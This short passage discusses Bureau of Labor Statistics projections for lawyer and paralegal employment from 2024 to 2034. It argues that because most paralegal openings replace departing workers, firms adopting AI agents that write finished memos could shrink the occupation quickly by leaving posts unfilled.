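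The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of lawyers will grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, slightly above the 3% it expects for all occupations, and that the number of paralegals will barely change. These projections rely on past trends and assume that employers adopt new technology gradually. That assumption has usually been sound, but the Bureau made these projections before firms had AI agents that could produce a finished memo.

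The Bureau forecasts little change in the number of paralegals but still expects about 39,300 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is about one opening for every ten of the 376,000 paralegal jobs. Firms could therefore cut the number of paralegals quickly without layoffs by leaving posts empty. If they filled only half of the openings, the occupation would shrink by about 5% in a year, and job applicants would notice first.
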